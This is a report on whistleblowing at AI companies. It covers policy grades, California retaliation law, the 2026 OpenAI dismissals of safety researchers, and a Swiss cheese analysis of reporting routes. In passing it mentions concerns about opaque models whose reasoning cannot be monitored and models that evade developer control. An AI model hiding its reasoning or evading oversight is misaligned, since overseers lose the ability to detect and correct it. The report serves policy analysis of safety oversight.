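| Company | Policy quality (out of 10) | Governance and accountability |
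|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | F |

The top three scores for policy quality are almost the same, but those companies' governance grades range from B to C-, so something other than the written policy must explain most of the difference. Anthropic's unusual structure probably helped its grade, because a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a growing share of its directors. The governance grade is therefore not a grade for whistleblowing, although people could easily read it as one.

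Google DeepMind's score of 5.6 needs particular caution because it rests largely on Google's survey answers, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The two assessments used different criteria and compared Google with different companies, so both could be right.

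The low scores have a different weakness, which is that missing information counts as zero, so a company with a good but secret system scores the same as a company with no system. DeepSeek's zero means it has disclosed nothing useful, which isn't evidence that it ignores its staff. However, its staff don't have the reassurance that a framework for protecting AI whistleblowers might offer, because China has no such framework.

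AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive in January, but the Institute scored Anthropic's 0.3 points higher in the summer. Anthropic had updated its policy in March, so the two organisations were not comparing the same documents. The gap is also too small to mean much. The two assessments are not fully independent, because AIWI supported the Institute's research on policy quality.

Meta has a reasonable policy but a bad reputation. The Index gives the policy 4.7 but criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees who have watched their company silence a former colleague are unlikely to feel safer after reading its policy. OpenAI's record may look different in the next edition, because the Index collected its evidence for this one four months before the October dismissals.

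### What insiders told AIWI

The grades depend mostly on documents, but AIWI also interviewed and anonymously surveyed people who might have to use the systems. A large share of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. In the survey, one insider said they were poorly informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Others suspected that a report would be ineffective, or that the channel was a trap that would make their working lives harder.

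AIWI does not publish how many people it interviewed, how it found them or which companies they worked for, so "a large share" could mean six people out of ten or sixty out of a hundred. People who agree to talk to an organisation for whistleblowers may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. AIWI was also gathering support for a campaign. The findings date from 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, so some of those insiders may be better informed today.

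The finding about awareness is still believable, partly because AIWI says research on other industries has found the same problem. It is also the easiest finding for a company to check, with an anonymous survey asking all employees where they would report a skipped test and whether they would expect retaliation. Published results would be more reliable than AIWI's interviews.

Some experienced advisers share the insiders' suspicion. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, which advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially when a company's legal department handles the reports. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is a good reason to see a lawyer early, but it doesn't measure how likely retaliation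 is. Most insiders report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going to a regulator. Employers also rarely punish people for reports they don't know about.

### Why do companies keep the details private?

Few companies have explained why they keep their whistleblowing policies private. Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered Transformer when it asked whether they would publish theirs. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy is private because it "only applies to xAI employees". The same is true of most companies' whistleblowing policies, including published ones in other industries. The policy also matters to people deciding whether to work at xAI.

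A stronger reason is that the document reveals little. A company could publish an excellent policy and ignore it, while another keeps an ordinary one private and takes every report seriously. Publication also costs staff time, and critics may seize on one clumsy sentence. AIWI accepts that a good policy does not guarantee a good system, but replies that outsiders can at least find the gaps in a public one. OpenAI's experience supports AIWI here, since the company published a thin policy, received detailed criticism and now has a better one. (It was revising the policy anyway, but the criticism can hardly have made the result worse.)

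Transformer reports that executives also fear strong channels could make their companies unmanageable or give staff an excuse to release trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is a stronger reason to have internal channels than to avoid them. A policy about deadlines and investigators also contains no trade secrets.

The worry about manageability has more merit, because researchers at an AI company disagree constantly about whether a model is safe enough, and the company could not release anything if each disagreement led to a formal inquiry. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its policy, saying that safety concerns often require a lot of context and are usually best discussed in ordinary meetings. It also warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

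This is reasonable for most concerns, but not for a few, which a company could define in advance. It might require an independent review whenever an employee reports, with supporting test results, that a release could cause mass casualties. Few employees could meet that condition, so the rule would not make the company unmanageable. The researcher in report C could meet it, and would then get a decision on whether the safeguards work.

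Confidentiality is the best reason for keeping outcomes private. If a company announced that it had upheld one report about biological testing, everyone on a team of four would know that one of them had written it. Annual totals for broad categories would mostly avoid this problem. In a 2024 Dutch study cited by AIWI, more than half of the companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute gives Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that do so each year.

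### What outsiders still cannot know

Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety reports employees make, how many the companies uphold, or how long they take to respond, because no AI company regularly publishes these figures. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally shared some information about the use of its system during a review of its safety framework with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Under SB 53, directors of the largest developers should now see the reports and the company's responses every quarter, but the public will not. California's annual summaries, due from 2027, will cover only reports that employees make to the Attorney General.

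Outsiders also can't tell whether an internal report has ever delayed a release. At OpenAI, for instance, the compliance team may send a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the company has not disclosed how often this happens or what the committee did in response. Without that information, the public can't know whether the committee has acted on several warnings or never received one.

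Even an accurate count of reports would be hard to interpret by itself. Two reports in a year could mean that a company has few problems, that its managers solve most of them in ordinary meetings, or that its staff are afraid. The share of anonymous reports would help distinguish these explanations, because employees who trust the company have less reason to hide their names. It would also help to know whether whistleblowers were more likely to have left a year later than colleagues in similar jobs who had not reported anything.

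## Can a dismissed AI safety employee show that it was retaliation?

An employee who thinks she lost her job for reporting a danger has to prove it, and the company will almost always give a different reason. Even company figures showing that whistleblowers leave more often than their colleagues wouldn't explain why any one of them left. Her chances depend partly on how much the law requires her and the company each to prove.

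### What she has to prove

A retaliation claim usually has four parts:

1. The employee made a protected report.
2. The company knew about the report or suspected it.
3. The company harmed her, for instance by dismissing or demoting her.
4. The report was a reason for the harm.

Suppose the evaluator in report B emails the head of safety that her team skipped a promised biological test, and she is dismissed three weeks later. In California, she can fairly easily show that her report was protected, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks. Her email proves that the company knew about the report, and the dismissal is the adverse action. Reporting anonymously would have made retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because she would also have to show that her managers worked out who she was.

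Most disputes are about the fourth part. Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining, so the employee usually has to rely on indirect evidence. A short gap between the report and the dismissal helps her, and so does a good performance review from the month before. It also helps if the company kept colleagues who broke the same rule, or has changed its explanation for the dismissal.

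### Who has to prove what?

California divided the burden of proof between employee and employer in 2003, after a series of corporate scandals and cover-ups, according to *Clear and Convincing or Preponderance of the Evidence*, a training article for lawyers. The rule is in § 1102.6 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* reproduces. The employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that her report was a "contributing factor" in the company's decision, though not necessarily the main one.

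The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for "legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had reported nothing. This is a much higher standard, which roughly means the company must show that its claim is highly probable.

Juries do not work in percentages, but a numerical example shows how the two standards interact. A jury might be 60% sure that the evaluator's report contributed to her dismissal, and also 60% sure that the company would have dismissed her anyway for mishandling files. She would win, because 60% meets her burden of proof but not the company's higher one.

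The company also has to prove that it would have dismissed her "anyway at that time", in the words of the model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), so a plan to review her performance the following spring would not be enough.

Some courts used to apply a different test, *McDonnell Douglas*, borrowed from discrimination law. Under that test, the company only has to give a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. In 2022 the California Supreme Court settled in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* that § 1102.6 governs these claims instead. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Supreme Court Clarifies Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* (2022), the court thought the older test would defeat the legislature's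 aim of expanding protection.

The choice of test matters most when a company has two reasons for firing someone. Perhaps the evaluator did mishandle files, and executives also wanted her gone because of her report. Since the stated reason is true, she would struggle to show that it was a pretext. Under § 1102.6 she doesn't have to show that, and the company must prove that it would have fired her over the files alone. Proof of pretext still helps her, since a company can hardly show that it would have acted on a reason it made up.

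*California Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Whistleblower Claims*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that employers now find it harder to win before trial. This gives them more reason to settle, because a jury could see their internal messages at trial.

SB 53 uses the same two steps for covered employees, and Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar standard. The pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would probably use the two steps as well, because it borrows its procedure from the law for airline workers, which uses them. The bill would therefore change little about proof in California, though it could help employees in states with less favourable tests. The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further than any of these laws, because it has the court presume that the report caused the harm.

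### Arbitration clauses

Many American employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration. An arbitrator should apply the same burdens of proof as a court, but there is no jury, the hearing is usually private, and neither side has much right of appeal. The employee also often gets less access to the company's documents. That can decide a retaliation case, because the best evidence of managers' motives is usually in their own messages.

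Sayidali and colleagues say that companies use these arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of view. Coworkers who want to know whether it is safe to report may never learn what the arbitrator found. Sarbanes-Oxley bans such clauses and the federal bill would too, but California's § 1102.5 and SB 53 do not, and federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. An employee with a strong claim under California law may therefore have to pursue it in private arbitration. Companies can fairly say that cases about secret technology need some confidentiality, but a judge can seal sensitive documents without closing the whole case.

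### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand and control. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to read this reasoning.

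In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt.

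Korbak worked with outside evaluators as part of his job. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's messaging system and, he says, through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

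Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development. Over a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Balesni says the investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential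 information.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and never explained in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any |
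| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni called the company's stated reasons a pretext. All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

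OpenAI denies retaliating. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, it said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong.

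On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and continue open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

Three weeks later, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three employees had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November, but such a letter, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a reply. The letter also mentions two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly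 monitoring its newest models in tests. It does not identify either as one of the three.

### Would the law have protected what they did?

The law probably did not protect the researchers' contacts with outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, as saying that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to private AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock spoke before the researchers had given their account, and he withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right.

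The researcher's contacts could be innocent and still not be legally protected. If OpenAI had authorised a conversation, he was doing his job by having it. Dismissing him for it might be unfair, but under at-will employment it would usually be lawful.

The researchers would have to base a whistleblower claim on what they said inside the company. Under § 1102.5, they would need reasonable cause to believe that the problem violated a law. No obvious law requires a developer to keep its model's reasoning readable or to give METR more access. They might have a case if OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its safety framework, because SB 53 would make breaking the promise illegal.

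SB 53 also covers some dangers that break no law, including those from models that evade their developer's control. NPR reports that all three worked on teams that focus on safety and on making models follow human intentions, so they may well be covered employees, although that depends on their duties. It would be harder to show that the danger was both specific and catastrophic, as the law requires. Evidence that a particular model was hiding dangerous plans might be enough, but a general warning that the industry is moving towards opaque designs might not be.

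They also raised their concerns as proposals, while § 1102.5 and SB 53 protect disclosures of information. A document arguing that companies should avoid a type of model is mostly an opinion about policy. If it explains what a planned model would do and why nobody could monitor it, it also discloses information. Under the *Kolla's* ruling on § 1102.5, it would not matter that the chief scientist already knew that information.

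California's Attorney General later made a related argument in a suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. He alleged that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests, created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. An employee who had warned about unsafe tests could cite the suit to help show that she reasonably believed there was a violation, but a court would judge her belief by what she knew when she reported. The suit would help the two employees who warned about monitoring during tests more than someone who objected to a new architecture.

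### What a court would need to find

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after a leak inquiry, that it had not approved Signal, and that Korbak's job included working with METR. It would also be easy to prove that OpenAI knew about their concerns, because it praised "their willingness to speak up" in its statement and Balesni had posted in a channel that included the chief scientist.

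A court would then have to decide, separately for each researcher, whether any of the concerns was a protected report, whether it contributed to the dismissal, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed that person anyway. The public evidence on whether the concerns contributed is mixed. The three had recently been challenging decisions about monitoring and outside access, and OpenAI dismissed them together. But the dismissals came soon after a leak about a closely guarded subject, and OpenAI could point to any colleagues who signed the same public letter as Wang and kept their jobs.

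The use of Signal would raise a similar question. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If OpenAI knew that other staff used them for work and did nothing, a court might doubt that using them was a serious reason for dismissal. OpenAI's explanation would look stronger if it had dismissed or disciplined others for the same thing.

Neither side can use disappearing messages to prove whether the researchers shared anything secret. In California, this should hurt OpenAI more if the case reaches the second step, where OpenAI needs clear and convincing evidence. But the researchers would have to get that far first, and a jury might wonder why they had let the messages disappear.

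A court might never need to decide whether anyone leaked anything. An employer that dismisses an employee only because it sincerely but wrongly believes she leaked its secrets has not retaliated. Proof of a leak would not fully protect OpenAI if it would have only warned a less outspoken researcher for the same leak. Either side would need OpenAI's investigation file, its written policies and the messages of the executives who made the decision. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, so readers can't judge the strength of its evidence from its silence.

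### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in an interview that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it, and that the company questioned him about his views on safety and security before dismissing him. He also says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for sharing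 a safety preparations document with outside researchers, though he thought he had removed anything sensitive from it. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

In the other case, from January 2026, which did not involve outsiders, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress that cites the Wall Street Journal, says she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she flatly denies.

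Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. That seems too pessimistic for California, where she would only have to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, for example by citing a complaint that the male employee made before she objected to the launch. But OpenAI would have to prove this only if her report was protected, and much of what she objected to may have been legal.

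The table shows how far each law would cover the concerns in the three cases, if the employees' accounts are accurate.

| Concern | § 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it had been law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about weak security | Only if he reasonably believed that the weakness broke a law | Not yet law | Probably, as an AI security vulnerability |
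| The executive's warnings about adult mode and child safety | Only for anything she reasonably believed to be illegal | Probably not, because the harm is not of a kind on its list | Probably, if the danger was substantial and specific |
| The three researchers' internal warnings about opaque models | Only if they reasonably believed that a law or binding framework forbade them | Possibly, if the danger was specific and large enough | Possibly, if the danger was specific and OpenAI had failed to respond to it |
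| The researchers' contacts with outside safety organisations | No | No | No |

The federal bill would have helped most in the first two cases. It would not have changed the last row. Two of the three cases involve disputes over what employees may share with outside researchers.

### Why unclear rules deter people

An employee can see that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues who worked with outside safety groups, but she can't see the investigation file. She can't tell whether they did something she would never do or something she does every week, so her safest choice is to stop talking to outsiders altogether. A useful conversation with an outside group like METR brings her little personal benefit, while a mistake could make her lose her career and unvested equity.

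Even if all three clearly broke a rule, staff who don't know which rule will also avoid a lot of permitted work. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and current staff have said little in public, so it is hard to know how widespread the fear is.

Mowshowitz, who reproduces parts of the researchers' letter, notes that they asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. He says a key early test will be whether the rules are clear and good. OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons not to discuss three individuals, but it can still publish a rule for everyone else.

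The company does have secrets worth protecting, and competitors hire each other's staff. In late November, OpenAI accused Apple of gaining confidential information by rehiring an employee who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple denies using him for this. (OpenAI has also objected to Apple's alleged monitoring of a former employee's personal messages. Asking current staff to unlock their phones during a leak inquiry is different, but many of them will have noticed the resemblance.)

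Secrecy can even help safety. After The Information's story, Pachocki worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a new design makes models stronger but more opaque, publishing how it works could spread the problem that Balesni and Korbak wanted to prevent.

### What a clear rule could look like

Anthropic has partly defined what employees may share with outsiders. When it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" in October, it said that employees should share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. An engineer can follow that rule without guessing. But it would also exclude details of the subject that worried OpenAI's researchers, since an outsider can't easily judge whether a design will be hard to monitor without knowing something about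 it. A better rule might let a few named evaluators see even this information, on company premises and under a confidentiality agreement.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise that the assessors' access can include source code and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work, depending on the evaluation. An employee who takes part in one of these discussions has much better evidence that the company allowed the conversation than someone who messages an outside researcher.

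The new arrangement is less helpful to a worried employee if OpenAI doesn't choose them to speak to the evaluators. Mother Jones (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can speak only to researchers the company has approved. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

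Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo could therefore tell the public if it couldn't speak to the people it needed to, but that wouldn't protect an employee who approached Apollo on her own.

OpenAI could let any employee contact the assessors about a safety concern through an approved channel that keeps records, and list the subjects that employees need written permission to discuss. It could also promise not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake about those limits, which would make its general assurance that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes something staff could rely on. A company could still dismiss someone who secretly gave a model architecture to a journalist. In a dispute like Balesni's, both sides could compare what the employee sent with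 the written permission.

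## Does the Swiss cheese model fit employee reporting?

OpenAI's outside assessors could give its staff another place to take a concern, if the company lets employees approach them. How much this helps depends on why the existing routes fail. If a manager misjudged the evidence, someone else may judge it better, but an employee who is afraid to speak to anyone won't use the new route either.

AIWI has used the Swiss cheese model from accident research to explain why every reporting route matters. When it launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in 2025, it told readers who liked the model that it wanted protections to be as strong as possible at every level. It added that its focus on internal channels did not make legal protection or independent support less important. The model is useful for finding weaknesses in each route, but it is a poor guide to how well the routes work together.

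### Reason's model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model with help from people in industry. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the first version to 1987, when Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched it on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Nuclear engineers already practised "defence in depth", placing several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Reason and Wreathall extended the idea to managers' decisions. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese.

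*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, contains the best-known version of the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. The holes continually open, close and move, and harm follows only when the holes in many slices momentarily line up.

Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, senior managers and people who write procedures. Those decisions need not have been mistakes, and the conditions they create can lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions offered the better chance of prevention, because an organisation can find and fix them before an accident, while the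 exact form of the next active failure is hard to predict.

Report B, in which the company skips a promised biological test, could involve both an active failure and a latent condition. The director who cancels the test commits the active failure. The latent condition could be an old decision to have the reporting portal send each complaint to the head of the department concerned. That decision may have been sensible for complaints about expenses, and it does no visible harm until someone reports the director and the portal sends him the complaint.

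Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues divide the more detailed theory behind the picture into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that lead to them, supervision, and the influence of the wider organisation. An investigator who applied all four to report B would ask why the director cancelled the test, whether his team was short of staff, who should have checked his decision, and whether executives' bonuses depended on the launch date.

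### Six layers for a worried employee

An employee with a safety concern might have six layers available to her.

| Layer | How it can help | A typical hole |
|---|---|---|
| Team discussion | Her manager can fix the problem the same day | He treats a serious warning as an ordinary disagreement |
| Internal channel | Someone outside the team checks the evidence | The investigator can't read a test log, or reports to the executive who approved the release |
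| Board | Directors can overrule executives | They see one line in a quarterly summary, after the release |
| Independent advice | A lawyer or outside expert helps her judge the problem and choose a route | She can't legally show the expert her evidence |
| Regulator | Officials can investigate, and some can restrict a model | No law forbids the release, or the office has no technical staff |
| The public | Voters and customers put pressure on the company and on legislators | She can't publish her evidence without breaching a non-disclosure agreement, so nobody can check her claim |

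Most of the layers in Reason's examples, such as an automatic shutdown at a power plant, respond to a hazard whether or not anyone has complained. In employee reporting, a concern about an AI model reaches the next layer only if someone takes it there, and that is often the same employee each time. The board, for example, can't overrule a decision unless someone tells it about the decision.

Independent advice is also an unusual barrier, because a lawyer can't delay a launch but can tell the employee which official can, and how to approach that official without losing her protection. The order is typical but can vary. In report A, for example, the employee may do better to start with the regulator.

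The whole series can also count as one slice in a larger stack, alongside safety tests, the model's own safeguards, security measures and outside audits. Some of these can catch a danger that no employee reports.

### When one cause disables several layers

A simple calculation shows why several imperfect layers are attractive. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a manager fails to deal with 30% of the serious concerns he hears, the internal channel with 40%, and the regulator with 50%. Suppose also that these failures are independent, which means that a failure in one layer makes a failure in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all three miss a concern is then:

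0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

Only 6% of serious concerns get past all three, although even the best layer misses 30% by itself.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that fear of dismissal stops the employee from telling anyone. In those cases all three layers fail together. In the other 80% they work as before. The total is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.248

The layers now miss 24.8% of serious concerns, more than four times as many as before, although none of them has become worse at handling the concerns it receives. Fear is a common-cause failure, meaning one cause that disables several safeguards at once. The next table compares ways to reduce that figure.

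| Change to the example | Serious concerns missed |
|---|---|
| None: three layers and a 20% chance of silence | 24.8% |
| Add a fourth reporting channel that misses half of what it receives | 22.4% |
| Add any number of further channels | Never below 20% |
| Keep three channels, but halve the chance of silence to 10% | 15.4% |
| Keep three channels and the 20% chance of silence, but add an audit that finds half of the remaining problems without anyone's report | 12.4% |

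A fourth channel barely helps, because an employee who is afraid to use three channels is also afraid to use the fourth. The audit misses as many problems as the fourth channel does, but adding it halves the share of problems missed overall because it doesn't depend on the employee speaking up. An auditor who relied on staff interviews would lose much of this advantage. Nobody knows the real probabilities at any AI company, but whatever they are, adding channels can't bring the share missed below the share of concerns that employees are too frightened to raise anywhere.

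If the company tested each layer separately and multiplied the miss rates, it would underestimate how many serious concerns all three layers miss. If silence counts as a miss, the individual rates are 44%, 52% and 60%, which multiply to about 14%, but the true figure is 24.8%.

Money, lack of time and bad evidence can also be common causes of failure, as fear can. An employee with most of her wealth in locked equity may keep quiet inside the company, with regulators, and even after she resigns. If a launch is two weeks away, a three-month deadline for feedback, a quarterly report to the board and an official investigation are all too slow. If a test underestimates what a model can do, the manager, the investigator, the directors and the regulator may all rely on the same wrong result.

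Two years before his article for doctors, Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that an organisation's culture is uniquely suited to creating and sustaining gaps that line up through its defences, because culture is pervasive. At a company where people learn that criticism ends careers, a manager may be too afraid to pass on an employee's concern, and an investigator who agrees with her may hesitate to write that down. If OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 frightened other staff as much as Korbak says, they weakened several layers of defence at once, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

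### How one layer changes another

A failed report can make the next one harder, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose the evaluator in report B tells her manager about the skipped test and he does nothing. The company now knows who objected, so she may have less evidence to show a regulator and little chance of staying anonymous. If this raised the regulator's chance of missing the concern from 50% to 80%, the total chance of a miss in the first calculation would rise from 6% to 9.6%, even if she were not afraid.

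A layer can also weaken the others, because people may be less careful when they expect someone else to check. A manager may approve a risky release because he expects the safety committee to catch any mistake, while the committee assumes that he has already checked.

But layers can also strengthen each other, and the law is the best example. In one sense the law is a layer, because it gives the employee a regulator to report to. In the invented example with fear, removing the regulator would raise the share of missed concerns by about five percentage points, from 24.8% to 29.6%. The law also affects the other layers by protecting employees from retaliation. If that protection halved the chance of silence, the share of missed concerns would fall by more than nine points, to 15.4%. Much of that gain would come from employees who felt safe enough to tell their own managers and never needed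 the regulator.

With other figures, the regulator could matter more than the protection. But anyone who draws the law only as a slice near the end of the row will count the regulator's effect and overlook the protection's. Koch has observed that the law may also improve the internal channels.

Legal protection reduces fear only if employees know about it and trust it. A researcher may be too frightened to speak even if she expects to win her case in three years. SB 53 provides for temporary court orders that could return her to work before the case ends, and this might reduce fear more than a larger payment at the end would.

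### The cost of false alarms and leaks

Employees who report a danger can be wrong, and acting on a mistaken warning wastes money and time. Reason's diagram leaves this out, because harm is the only thing that can get through the cheese, so every extra slice looks like an improvement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's staff raise 96 concerns in a year that turn out to be harmless. If every concern goes to three layers, and each layer has an independent 10% chance of delaying a release over a harmless one, the company will have about 26 unnecessary delays. With six layers, it will have about 45.

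The real number would probably be lower, because an employee who gets a good explanation from her manager usually drops the matter. That is a reason to start with the most informal layer when there is time, and to demand strong evidence before one layer can stop a release by itself.

False alarms can also weaken the layers. Reason gives untrustworthy alarms as an example of a latent condition, because people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. A safety committee that has investigated ten harmless concerns may read the eleventh less carefully. An investigator can reduce this risk by explaining to each employee why her concern was harmless, which also helps her judge the next one.

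The other drawback is that dangerous information may leak. In report C, where the company lawfully releases a dangerous model, the researcher's evidence includes the manipulation that gets the model to plan and carry out an attack. Every additional person who receives it could pass it on, and publishing it in full might cause the attack she wants to prevent. She should therefore give a journalist much less than she shows a colleague, which leaves the journalist less able to judge whether she is right. Some holes in the last layers are thus deliberate, and the company should not close them by showing everyone all the evidence.

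### The model's critics

Safety researchers have argued about the Swiss cheese model for more than twenty years. Nancy Leveson, who developed a rival method, calls it another version of the domino model from the 1930s, in which each event causes the next. *Good and bad reasons* quotes her further objection that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, rejects the comparison of Reason's model with a row of dominoes. The first domino's fall is enough to bring down the last, but in Reason's model, if one barrier fails, the next will normally hold, so an accident happens only when every barrier fails. Hopkins calls these failures "but-for" causes because the accident would not have happened if any one of them had been avoided.

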